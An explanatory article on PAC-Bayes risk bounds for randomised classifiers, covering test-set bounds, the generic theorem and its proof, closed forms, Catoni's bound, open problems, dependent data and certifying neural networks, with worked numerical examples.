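# PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised classifiers: how they are computed and whether they track test error

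## What the bound promises and what it is compared with

In statistical learning theory, a PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the error rate of a randomised classifier on new data. A classifier is a rule that assigns one of a few labels to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A randomised classifier is a collection of such rules with a probability attached to each, and it draws a rule afresh for every prediction. The bound depends on how many mistakes the collection makes on a sample and on how far learning has moved the probabilities from values set beforehand.

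The ordinary, simpler way to judge a classifier is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count its mistakes on them. That count also gives a guarantee, usually a good one, and is the natural standard to compare a PAC-Bayes bound with.

### Risk and measured error

The risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a new example. We can't observe the risk because we don't know the distribution the examples come from, but we can measure the empirical error, which is the share of mistakes on a finite sample. The empirical error is called the training error when the sample is the training data, and the held-out error or test error when the sample was not used to train or choose the classifier.

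Any guarantee that links error on observed examples to error on future ones needs an assumption about the data. The usual assumption is that all examples, including future ones, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and everything else depends on it. For example, a bound computed on Wall Street Journal articles does not limit the error rate on tweets (Seldin, 2025, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*).

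If a classifier is fixed before the sample is seen, it errs on each example with probability equal to its risk, so its empirical error is an unbiased estimate of that risk. The estimate is no longer unbiased if the sample helped to pick the classifier. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by one trial shot each. If enough poor archers turn up, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Similarly, suppose 1,000 classifiers guess independently at random between two labels on ten examples. Each has a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does so is about 62%. A classifier that does so has a training error of zero and a risk of one half.

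A flexible model can represent a very large number of candidate predictors. In an extreme example from Seldin, a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date. There are 2n students, and the learner sees n random draws from them and may use any table that maps IDs to "even" or "odd". Some table always fits the sample perfectly. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and the table's predictions for them are no better than guesses, so its risk is at least 1/4. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, also has zero training error on almost any data, and large neural networks can often fit their training sets perfectly. For such models, a low training error is compatible with almost any risk.

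Because a sample can always be unrepresentative, the guarantees come with a failure probability, written δ. Typically, they state that the risk is at most B with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. The value of B for a particular trained classifier is called its certificate. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the example of a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. Once the sample is drawn, the risk is a fixed number and the limit either holds or does not. The 0.99 therefore describes the procedure, which would give a wrong limit at most once in a hundred times if it were repeated on many fresh samples.

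The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the term "probably approximately correct", or PAC, for problems in which some candidate classifier makes no errors. As Alquier explains, the correct value of the risk is then zero, and the learned classifier's risk is approximately zero with high probability. The term is now used for high-probability bounds of this kind in general, including those for noisy problems where no perfect classifier exists.

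### The test-set bound

The simplest guarantee uses only held-out data. Let the classifier make k mistakes on m held-out examples. If its risk were p, the probability of seeing k or fewer mistakes would be the binomial tail

Bin(m, k, p) = Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) p^j (1 − p)^(m − j),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of m. This probability falls as p rises. The bound is the largest p at which it is still at least δ. Any higher risk would have made so good a result too improbable, and the reasoning goes wrong only on the fraction δ of samples that flatter the classifier that much.

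If a classifier makes 5 errors on 100 held-out points and δ = 0.05, the bound on its risk is 10.2%, about twice the observed error rate. A classifier with a risk of 10.2% would make five or fewer errors on 100 points 5% of the time, whereas one with a risk of 5% would do so about 62% of the time.

A looser form is easier to handle in proofs. It rests on the Chernoff inequality, by which the binomial tail is at most exp(−m · kl(k/m, p)) whenever p is above k/m. Here kl is the binary kl, a measure of how different two coins are:

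kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The bound is the largest p for which kl(k/m, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m. In the example, the right-hand side is ln(20)/100, or about 0.030. No formula solves for p directly, but a computer can quickly find it by trial, and the answer is about 12%. Replacing kl(q, p) with the smaller quantity 2(p − q)² gives a bound you can compute by hand, k/m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is 17% in this example.

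How much the choice matters depends on the error rate. These are the limits for 100 held-out points at δ = 0.05:

| Errors observed | Binomial tail | Chernoff (binary kl) | Square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 12.2% | 17.2% |
| 38 | 47% | 50% | 50% |

With no test errors, the Chernoff form equals the binomial tail bound, and the square-root form is four times too large. With many errors, the two looser forms nearly coincide. The binomial tail bound is never worse than either, and there is little room to improve on it because, as Langford notes, it fails on exactly a fraction δ of samples for a classifier with a large enough risk. He recommends it over the common practice of reporting the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, which gives an interval of zero width whenever a classifier makes no test errors, however few the test examples.

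Held-out points cannot help to train the classifier, and when examples are few, each one matters. Seldin considers the two extremes. With one example held out, the test error is either 0 or 100%. With one example left for training, most methods produce a classifier that always repeats that example's label, so the held-out data give a good estimate of the risk of a useless classifier. Less extreme splits can still leave too little data for testing, since ten held-out points classified without error only limit the risk to 26%. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on the withheld examples would have been enough to reduce the risk from one half to zero. This trade-off is most severe for samples of about 30 to 60 points, the range that Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) examine in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*

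Retraining on all the data after the test does not solve the problem, because the guarantee applies only to the classifier that was tested. In *Some Theory For Practical Classifier Validation*, Bax and Le (2015) describe one way to extend it to the retrained classifier. They add the rate at which the two classifiers disagree to the bound, since at worst every disagreement is a new error. Estimating that rate requires further examples, but they do not need labels.

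A test set becomes part of the selection if a team tries a second method because the first did badly on it, then keeps whichever did better. Seldin shows the standard correction, which is to divide δ by the number of candidates. If the 100 points above had been used to pick the best of 20 classifiers, the binomial limit for the chosen classifier, which made 5 errors, would be about 14.4% instead of 10.2%.

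### Randomised classifiers, priors and posteriors

Dividing δ equally works for 20 candidate classifiers but not for a neural network, whose weights can take a continuum of values. We can also divide δ unequally, giving larger shares to the classifiers we expect to do well, as long as we fix the shares before seeing the data. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to continuous families by bounding the risk of a distribution over classifiers instead of the risk of a single classifier.

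The prior P is a distribution over classifiers that the analyst chooses without using the data on which the bound is evaluated. The posterior Q is the distribution over classifiers that learning produces, and it may depend on all the data. The stochastic classifier, also called the Gibbs classifier, draws a classifier from Q for each prediction. Its risk and empirical error are the Q-weighted averages of the individual classifiers' risks and empirical errors.

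The distance that learning has covered from P to Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a finite set of classifiers it is

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(c) ln(Q(c)/P(c)),

with the sum running over the classifiers c, and its unit is the nat (the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). Two classifiers, A and B, are enough to see how it behaves. Let the prior give each a probability of one half. If the posterior stays there, the divergence is zero. If the data favour A and the posterior moves to 90% A and 10% B, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, about 0.37 nats. Putting everything on A costs ln 2, about 0.69. Now let the prior give A only 1%. The same 90/10 posterior is 3.8 nats away, and certainty about A is 4.6 nats away. With a prior of zero on A, any posterior that uses A is infinitely far off and the bound is useless.

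A PAC-Bayes bound adds to the empirical error a penalty that grows with the divergence of the posterior from the prior and shrinks as the sample gets larger. Seldin likens it to a restaurant where guests pay on leaving for the dishes they took. Older bounds depend on the richness of the whole family of classifiers, more like a buffet that charges at the door.

The words "prior" and "posterior" have different meanings in PAC-Bayes than in Bayesian statistics. A PAC-Bayes prior need not express a belief, and a badly chosen one makes the bound large but leaves it valid, whereas a Bayesian prior does express a belief, and the conclusions suffer if it is wrong. A PAC-Bayes posterior can be any distribution, produced by any training method, not only the one that Bayes' rule gives from the prior and the likelihood. The bound holds for all posteriors at once, including the Bayesian one, which typically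 does not have the smallest bound.

The certificate bounds the average risk of classifiers drawn from the posterior Q, and a particular classifier or a majority vote can have a higher risk. Suppose Q puts 51% of its weight on A, which errs on 20% of inputs, and 49% on B, which never errs. The stochastic classifier has a risk of 10.2%, but the most probable member, A, has a risk of 20%. A majority vote weighted by Q always makes the same prediction as A, so its risk is also 20%. This is close to the maximum for a vote, which is twice the risk of the stochastic classifier, because at least half of the weight is wrong wherever the vote is wrong. A vote can also have a much lower risk than the average. If three equally weighted classifiers each err on a different third of the inputs, their average risk is one third, but their vote never errs. There is no comparable limit for a single member.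 When Q is spread over continuous weights, each individual network has probability zero and can be arbitrarily bad without changing the average. Langford acknowledges a similar limitation in his own certificates for support vector machines (a standard kind of linear classifier), which apply to the learned classifier only on the further assumption that voting does not increase the risk. He thinks this assumption is false in general but perhaps true in practice.

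John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in the late 1990s, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes theorems shortly afterwards. John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened McAllester's bound in 2001 by stating it in terms of the binary kl. Seeger simplified the proof a year later, and Andreas Maurer reduced one of the bound's terms in 2004. Olivier Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) developed another family of bounds. In 2021, Foong and colleagues still counted Catoni's bounds and the Langford–Seeger bound among the tightest known. Langford and Rich Caruana had already applied the method to neural networks in 2001, but interest grew sharply after 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained error bounds below 100% for networks with more weights than training examples.

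### Tightness and tracking

A bound on the risk is called non-vacuous if it is below 100%. This is a weak requirement, since a coin flip between two labels already has a risk of 50%. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) propose calling a bound tight only if it has the same order of magnitude as the best test errors in the literature for that dataset. The idea is that a tight bound should be close to the true risk, which has to be estimated by the error on a large held-out set.

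Someone who wants to know whether a classifier is good enough to use needs a tight bound. Someone who has several classifiers and wants the best one needs a bound that tracks: it should be lower for the classifiers whose held-out error is lower. These are different properties. Here are three invented classifiers, with held-out errors from a set so large that chance plays no part, and two invented bounds:

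| Classifier | Held-out error | Bound 1 | Bound 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 7.0% | 60% |
| B | 5% | 6.6% | 70% |
| C | 6% | 6.3% | 80% |

Bound 1 is within three percentage points of the true error for every classifier, but ranking the classifiers by it reverses their correct order. Bound 2 gives the correct order, although it is useless as a guarantee on the error.

If every bound is at most some margin above its classifier's risk, then the bounds must correctly order any two classifiers whose risks differ by more than that margin. Bound 1 can fail to do so because its margin is three points and the classifiers differ by at most two. Well-trained models of the same kind often differ by less than two points, so even a bound that most people would call tight may not settle their order. Test error is also noisy. On 1,000 held-out points, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about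 0.7 points, so when the bound and the test error disagree over a smaller difference than that, the cause may be noise in the test error.

In 2005, Langford suggested that a loose bound might still have the right "shape" for setting a parameter of a support vector machine. He also warned that picking the classifier with the lowest bound improves the worst case but does not imply a lower risk. He added that in many situations another criterion, such as training error, gives better results.

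## How the theorem works and which form gives the smallest number

Most PAC-Bayes bounds in use are special cases of one theorem, which Pascal Germain and colleagues proved in 2009 and Luc Bégin and colleagues restated in 2016. To apply the theorem, one chooses a function that compares the empirical error with the risk. Each choice gives a different bound, and on the same data one bound can be 50% larger than another.

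### The generic theorem

A classifier h has an empirical error q(h) on a sample of n examples and a risk p(h). Their Q-weighted averages, q and p, are the empirical error and risk of the stochastic classifier. A comparison function Δ(q, p) measures the gap between q and p. It must be convex, meaning its value at an average of several points is never more than the average of its values at those points. The squared difference (p − q)² and the binary kl are both convex.

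The analyst fixes the prior P, the function Δ and the failure probability δ before seeing the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

Δ(q, p) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + ln(I(n)/δ)] / n,

where

I(n) = max over r of Σ (from k = 0 to n) C(n, k) r^k (1 − r)^(n − k) e^(nΔ(k/n, r)).

Everything on the right-hand side of the inequality is computable, and so is q. The certificate is the largest p that satisfies it.

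The term I(n) is the average of e^(nΔ) over samples for one fixed classifier, taken at the risk r where that average is largest. A comparison function Δ that rises more steeply with p rules out more values of p, but it also has a larger I(n), which loosens the bound, so simply multiplying Δ by ten does not improve it.

### The proof

Foong and colleagues give the full proof, which begins with Jensen's inequality. Because Δ is convex, the gap between the averages, nΔ(q, p), is at most the average of the individual gaps nΔ(q(h), p(h)) under the posterior Q.

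That average still involves Q, which the learner may have picked because it looked good on this very sample. The next step, the change of measure, replaces it with an average over the prior. For any function φ of the classifier,

average of φ under Q ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(average of e^φ under P).

The proof subtracts KL(Q||P) from the left-hand side, which gives the Q-weighted average of ln(e^φ(h) P(h)/Q(h)). The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and in that average the weights Q(h) cancel, which leaves the average of e^φ under P. For example, if the prior gives classifiers A and B one half each, and φ is 3 for A and 0 for B, then a posterior of 90% A and 10% B has an average φ of 2.70. The right-hand side is 0.37 + 2.36, or about 2.72, so the inequality can be nearly exact.

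With φ(h) = nΔ(q(h), p(h)), the proof has reached

nΔ(q, p) ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln M,

where M is the average of e^(nΔ(q(h), p(h))) under the prior. M is a random number, because it depends on the sample. Markov's inequality limits it: a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So, except on a fraction δ of samples, M is at most its mean divided by δ.

This is the only step in the proof that involves chance, and M does not depend on the posterior Q. If M is not large for a given sample, the inequality therefore holds for every posterior at once. The learner can look at the data, try a thousand posteriors and keep the one with the smallest bound, and the bound needs no correction beyond its KL term.

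We still have to bound the mean of M without knowing the distribution of the data. M is an average over classifiers, and its mean is an average over samples. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, we can swap the two averages, so that we hold one classifier h fixed and average over samples first. The number of errors h makes follows a binomial distribution with risk r = p(h), and the average of e^(nΔ) is the sum in the definition of I(n). Since r is unknown, we use the value that makes this sum largest. For losses that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a lemma of Andreas Maurer shows that replacing each loss with a coin flip of the same mean never decreases the average of e^(nΔ).

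The exchange of averages fails if the prior depends on the sample, because a classifier that the prior favours because of the sample does not make a binomial number of errors on it. Suppose the earlier table of memorised student ID numbers is fitted to a sample of 1,000, and we put both prior and posterior entirely on that table. The KL divergence and the empirical error are then both zero. At δ = 0.025, the kl form below would give an upper bound of 0.8% on the risk, which is actually at least 25%.

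*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) describes the required order as an exchange between a learner and a verifier. The learner first sends the verifier a prior. The verifier then replies with the sample, and the learner sends back the result of training for the verifier to evaluate.

### The kl form

The most common choice for Δ is the binary kl. The cost I(n) then takes a simple form, because the factors r^k (1 − r)^(n − k) cancel against those in e^(n kl(k/n, r)):

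I(n) = Σ (from k = 0 to n) C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n − k).

Each term is the probability that a binomial variable with success probability k/n takes exactly its mean value, k. For most k this probability is of the order of 1/√n. There are n + 1 terms, so the sum grows like √n. Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved that it lies between √n and 2√n for n of at least 8. The upper limit gives the kl form:

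kl(q, p) ≤ K, where K = [KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The earlier version of the bound had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n). In Maurer's example with n = 10,000, a bound that the old theorem guaranteed to fail with probability at most 1 in 100 now has a failure probability of less than 1 in 10,000.

As a running example, let a stochastic classifier have an empirical error of 5% on n = 1,000 examples, with KL(Q||P) = 5 and δ = 0.025. Then ln(2√n/δ) is 7.84 and K is 0.0128. The certificate is 9.3%, the largest p with kl(0.05, p) ≤ 0.0128. The logarithm contributes more to it than the KL divergence. Near this point, each further nat of divergence adds about 0.2 percentage points.

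The PAC-Bayes bound contains a ln(2√n) term, whereas the Chernoff test-set bound has only ln(1/δ). A direct argument for one fixed classifier avoids the extra term, but Seldin notes that this argument does not combine with the PAC-Bayes analysis. The direct argument bounds the probability of one bad event, while the change of measure requires the average of e^(n kl). Maurer's lower limit shows that this average is at least √n, so the √n in the logarithm reflects its actual size.

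### Closed forms

Like the Chernoff test-set bound, the kl form must be inverted numerically. Training a network requires gradients, so an explicit formula is convenient, and the usual way to get one is again to replace kl(q, p) with a lower bound.

Pinsker's inequality, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives the square-root form:

p ≤ q + √(K/2).

In the running example this is 13.0%. Treating every coin as though it were as variable as a fair one loosens the bound. A coin that comes up heads 5% or 10% of the time varies much less from sample to sample, and the binary kl accounts for this.

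A refined inequality, kl(q, p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for p above q, keeps part of this effect. Solving it for p gives the quadratic form:

p ≤ (√(q + K/2) + √(K/2))² = q + K + √(2qK + K²).

This gives 10.1%. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, point out that the refined inequality beats Pinsker's only when the risk is below one quarter. They add two closed forms of their own. One of them,

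p ≤ q + K + √(2qK),

is never larger than the quadratic form and gives 9.9% here. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, had already derived the same formula by another route. The other new form replaces K in the quadratic form with (1 − q)K. It also gives 9.9% here and does better when the empirical error is large.

As with the test-set bounds, the forms differ most when the classifier makes no errors on the sample. The square-root form is then √(K/2), which shrinks like 1/√n, while the others shrink almost like 1/n. But when the posterior is far from its prior, the square-root form can be tighter than the quadratic form. If the KL divergence in the example were 500 instead of 5, the square-root form would give 55%, the quadratic form would exceed 100%, and the kl form would give 51%. García-Pérez and colleagues compare the closed forms over all values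 of q and K and find that the old square-root form is the tightest over the largest area. Inverting the binary kl numerically never gives a looser bound than any closed form, so there is no reason to report a closed form as the final certificate.

### Catoni's form and its free parameter

Another choice of comparison function makes the cost I(n) vanish. For a fixed number β > 0, let

Δ(q, p) = −ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) − βq.

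For a classifier with risk r, the average of e^(−βk) over a binomial number of errors k is (1 − r(1 − e^(−β)))^n. The other part of e^(nΔ) is exactly the inverse of this, so I(n) = 1 and its logarithm is zero. Solving for p gives Olivier Catoni's bound:

p ≤ [1 − exp(−βq − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

A larger value of the parameter β gives empirical error more weight in the bound relative to the KL divergence. The table compares the forms for the running example and for an otherwise identical classifier that makes no errors on the sample.

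| Form | Bound at 5% empirical error | Bound at 0% empirical error |
|---|---|---|
| kl form | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Square-root form | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Quadratic form | 10.1% | 2.6% |
| q + K + √(2qK) | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| Catoni, β = 0.1 | 14.3% | 9.1% |
| Catoni, β = 0.5 | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Catoni, β = 2 | 11.9% | 1.0% |

A well-chosen β gives a smaller bound than the kl form, but a badly chosen one gives a larger bound than the square-root form. The best β depends on the data. It is about 0.56 at 5% empirical error, and at zero error the bound keeps falling as β grows.

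Computing the bound for many values of β and reporting the smallest does not give a valid certificate. The bound for each β fails on a different set of samples, so the smallest can fail with probability greater than δ. For the same reason, an uncorrected test-set bound is not valid for the best of several classifiers.

An analyst who decides in advance to try β = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 can apply the same correction by dividing δ by ten. In the running example, the best of the ten bounds is then 8.9%, which is still below the kl form's. But whether a short list beats the kl form depends on the data. On the sample without errors, the best of the ten bounds is 1.7%, against 1.3% for the kl form.

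Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues remove the need for a list of candidate β values. They start from the kl form, which holds with probability 1 − δ, and use the fact that the binary kl is the maximum of Catoni's comparison function over β. On any sample where the kl is below K, the comparison function is also below K for every β. Catoni's bound therefore holds for all β at once, with ln(1/δ) replaced by ln(ξ(n)/δ), where ξ(n) is at most 2 + √(2n). At n = 1,000 this adds 3.8 nats, as much as dividing δ among about 47 candidate values would.

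Minimising over β gives a bound of 9.2% in the running example. The small gain over 9.3% comes only from using 2 + √(2n) in place of 2√n, because the generalised bound and the kl form are otherwise the same bound written in two ways. The generalised form is useful in practice because, for a fixed β, the posterior with the smallest bound is known. It gives each classifier a weight proportional to P(h) e^(−nβq(h)), so one can improve the posterior and β in turn. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses this form to certify language models that check other models' outputs for safety. Earlier work of this kind on language models used Catoni's bound with a fixed parameter.

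### How small the theorem can make the bound

Catoni's form and the kl form are two choices among infinitely many. Foong and colleagues asked how much a better comparison function could gain, and proved a limit. Remove the logarithmic term from the kl form, leaving

kl(q, p) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

On any given sample, no convex function Δ makes the generic theorem give a smaller number than this inequality. In the running example the inequality gives 8.4%, so the kl form is at most 0.9 percentage points above the smallest number any convex Δ could give.

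A convex function is the upper envelope of the planes that touch it from below. The average that defines I(n) has an exact formula for a plane, and I(n) for Δ is at least as large as I(n) for any of its planes. It follows that Δ(q, p) can exceed kl(q, p) by at most ln(I(n))/n, which is the amount that the theorem adds to the right-hand side. The bound from Δ therefore allows every p that the log-free inequality allows.

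Minimising Catoni's bound over β without a correction also gives the log-free number. Nobody has proved that this number is a valid bound, and Foong and colleagues call it the conjectured PAC-Bayes-kl bound. They proved that if the analyst fixes Δ before seeing the data, the expected value of the resulting bound over random samples is at least that of the log-free number, whatever the prior and the learning algorithm.

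They also searched numerically for good comparison functions, using a small neural network to represent Δ, with n = 30 and δ = 0.1. When the empirical error and the KL divergence were fixed, the learned function approached the best Catoni bound. They then made the pair switch at random between an error of 30% with a KL of 1 and an error of 40% with a KL of 50. No single β suits both cases. The kl form had a lower expected bound than any single Catoni form, and the learned function's expected bound was lower still, close to the log-free limit.

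If the posterior equals the prior, nothing has been learned from the sample, so it is in effect a held-out test set. The KL divergence is then zero, and the log-free inequality becomes the Chernoff test-set bound. With 50 errors on 1,000 examples and δ = 0.025, the Chernoff bound is 7.1%, the kl form gives 8.2%, and the binomial tail gives 6.5%. No comparison function can get below the Chernoff value, so the generic theorem can never match the binomial tail bound.

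When the posterior is a single classifier from a countable set, the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound is still looser than a union bound with unequal shares of δ. For example, a prior weight of e^(−5), about 0.7%, makes the KL divergence 5. If the classifier gets that share of δ, the Chernoff bound limits its risk to 8.4% and the binomial tail limits it to 7.9%, while the kl form gives 9.3%. PAC-Bayes is worth using only when the posterior spreads over many classifiers or the family is continuous.

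### Two open problems and what came after

Foong and colleagues left two questions open. The first is whether, for every distribution over datasets, some comparison function attains the log-free limit in expectation. If so, the log-free inequality is a valid bound, which would settle a problem Langford posed in his 2002 dissertation. The second is whether any PAC-Bayes bound, from this theorem or elsewhere, reduces to the binomial tail when the posterior equals the prior. Later work has only partly answered them.

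Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, showed that the inequality holds without the logarithmic term if q, p and the KL divergence are first averaged over all possible samples. In that case, kl(q, p) is at most KL/n. They also explained why the binary kl is the best choice for error rates and found the corresponding function for other kinds of loss. The averaged result does not certify a bound for the one sample at hand, and they state that the log-free bound remains unproven for that case.

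Guan and colleagues removed the logarithmic term from a high-probability bound for a finite set of classifiers with equal prior weights and a posterior concentrated on one of them. In a test with 50 linear classifiers and between 100 and 1,600 examples, their bound was below the kl form throughout. This is limited evidence on the open problem because, in the limit where their bound is tightest, it is the union bound with equal shares, which was already known to have no such term. With unequal prior weights, their bound applies the penalty for the smallest weight to every classifier. It also does not cover posteriors that spread over several classifiers, which are the reason for using PAC-Bayes.

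*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij et al., 2024) replaces the theorem with a bound whose penalty, for large n, depends on the KL divergence multiplied by the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the prior and posterior give to the same set of classifiers. It is at most 1, and it is small when learning has moved only a little of the probability. The penalty is therefore much smaller than with the KL divergence alone when the posterior moves a small amount of probability a long way. The bound still contains a logarithm of √n, so it does not resolve Langford's question, and its constants matter when n is small.

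Wu and Seldin's *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) comes closest to a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the binomial tail. It splits the expected loss into parts, applies a PAC-Bayes bound to the posterior's excess loss over reference classifiers, and applies the sharper binomial tail bound to the rest. This leaves open whether a single PAC-Bayes bound can do so.

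### When the examples are not independent

Jensen's inequality, the change of measure and Markov's inequality hold however the sample was drawn. The proof needs independent examples only at the end, where it requires the number of errors of a fixed classifier to be binomial. If the examples depend on one another, that number can vary much more from sample to sample, and the mean of M can exceed I(n).

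Dependence between examples can make the computed bound much too small. Suppose the 1,000 examples are 100 independent ones, each recorded ten times. The empirical error is still 5%, and the kl form with n = 1,000 gives 9.3%, but the correct calculation uses n = 100 and gives 22%. Successive sensor readings or video frames are less extreme cases of the same problem.

None of these bounds covers a change in the distribution after certification, which is a separate problem from dependence within the sample. Lamb and colleagues therefore require a new certificate whenever the monitored model, its settings or the mix of prompts changes.

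To extend the theorem to dependent data, one needs a substitute for the binomial step. Most results concern Markov chains, which are sequences in which the next state depends on the past only through the present one. A number called the pseudo-spectral gap, γ, measures how quickly such a chain forgets where it was. It is 1 for independent draws and close to 0 for a chain that forgets slowly. Karagulyan and Alquier, in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025), proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

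p ≤ q + 2λ(1 + 1/(nγ))/(n − 10λ) + [KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)]/(λγ),

for any λ between 0 and n/10 that the analyst fixes in advance. This bound is much looser than the ones for independent data. With the inputs of the running example and the most favourable λ, it gives 40% even when γ = 1, and 60% when γ = 0.5.

A further difficulty is that γ depends on the unknown distribution. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for time series also depended on unknown properties of the distribution, so nobody could compute them from data alone. Karagulyan and Alquier estimated γ from the observed sequence for chains with finitely many states. Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier (2026), in *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains*, extended this to inputs that are vectors of d numbers between 0 and 1, provided the chain's transition probabilities vary smoothly. Their method divides the input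 space into a grid and counts how often the sequence moves from each cell to each other cell.

The error of the estimate shrinks like 1/√n in one or two dimensions and like n^(−2/(d + 2)) when the dimension d is higher, up to logarithmic factors. Provably, no other estimator can do substantially better. In ten dimensions the rate is n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data.

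Subtracting a safety margin from the estimate and substituting the result for γ gives a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ, but only once ln(n) exceeds a constant that depends on the unknown chain, so users cannot check whether their sample is large enough. The margin is also wide. For one-dimensional inputs and δ = 0.025, it exceeds 1, the largest possible value of γ, until n reaches about 38,000, and the bound is infinite for smaller samples. The result shows that such a bound is possible in principle, but it does not yet provide certificates for samples of ordinary size.

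*Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) avoids estimating γ. It considers processes that restart, such as a queue that empties, so that the stretches between restarts are independent. The observer has to know when the restarts happen. The lengths of the stretches then replace γ, and a sample of n observations counts as roughly n/m independent ones, where m is the average length of a stretch. With 1,000 observations and restarts every ten steps on average, that is about 100, as in the example of the repeated records. A matching lower bound shows that this dependence on n and m is the best possible.

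One term in their bound, the contribution of very long stretches to the average length, still depends on the unknown distribution. An observer who knows a maximum length can set this term to zero and compute the whole bound. If long stretches are exponentially rare, the term is small compared with the rest of the bound, and Banerjee and Alquier show that a learner can ignore it when choosing a posterior. If very long stretches are more common, the term may not be small, and a number computed without it is not a guaranteed bound.

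## From a trained network to a certificate

An ordinary trained neural network is a single point in weight space. A Gaussian prior gives every single point probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the PAC-Bayes bound is useless. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the weights, which turns the network into a distribution over similar networks, and to train the distribution's centre and width together.

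### The procedure

These are the steps that Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, follow when the prior uses no data:

1. Choose the prior, an independent Gaussian for each weight. Its mean μ₀ is the weight's random initial value, and its standard deviation σ₀ is the same for all weights.
2. Start the posterior at the prior. The posterior has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ for every weight.
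3. Draw a network by setting each weight to μ + σv, where v is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian.
4. Compute this network's loss on a batch of examples and the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. Insert both into a closed-form PAC-Bayes bound.
5. Move every μ and σ a small step in the direction that lowers the result. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of passes through the data.
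6. Draw many networks from the finished posterior and count their errors on the certification data.
7. Compute the certificate from these errors and the KL divergence by inverting the binary kl twice.

Step 3 makes the noise trainable. With v held fixed, a small increase in μ changes the weight by the same amount, and a small increase in σ changes it by v times the increase. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, gives the effect of the weight on the loss, and multiplying this by v gives the effect of σ.

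The loss in step 4 can't be the error rate, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction and the gradient is then zero. The standard substitute is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It has no upper limit, but the bounds require a loss between 0 and 1. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore raise any probability below 0.00001 to that value and divide the cross-entropy by ln(100,000), about 11.5.

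When the network gives the correct label a probability of one half, the rescaled loss is only 0.06, although the network may well misclassify the example. The bound that training minimises therefore does not limit the error rate. The certificate is still valid, because it holds for any posterior and steps 6 and 7 compute it from actual errors.

### Estimating the empirical error

The empirical error of the stochastic classifier is an average over all the networks in the posterior. No formula gives this average for a neural network, but the errors of any single network are easy to count, so the analyst draws m networks from the posterior and averages their error rates. This estimate, q̂, could be too low by chance, and the certificate has to allow for that.

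Write kl⁻¹(q, c) for the largest p with kl(q, p) ≤ c. The first inversion gives an upper limit on the true empirical error q,

q ≤ q̄ = kl⁻¹(q̂, ln(2/δ′)/m),

which fails with probability at most δ′ over the draws of networks. The second inversion is the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound, with q̄ in place of q:

certificate = kl⁻¹(q̄, K), with K = [KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

This substitution is safe because the inversion is nondecreasing in its first argument. The PAC-Bayes bound fails with probability at most δ over the sample, so the whole calculation fails with probability at most δ + δ′.

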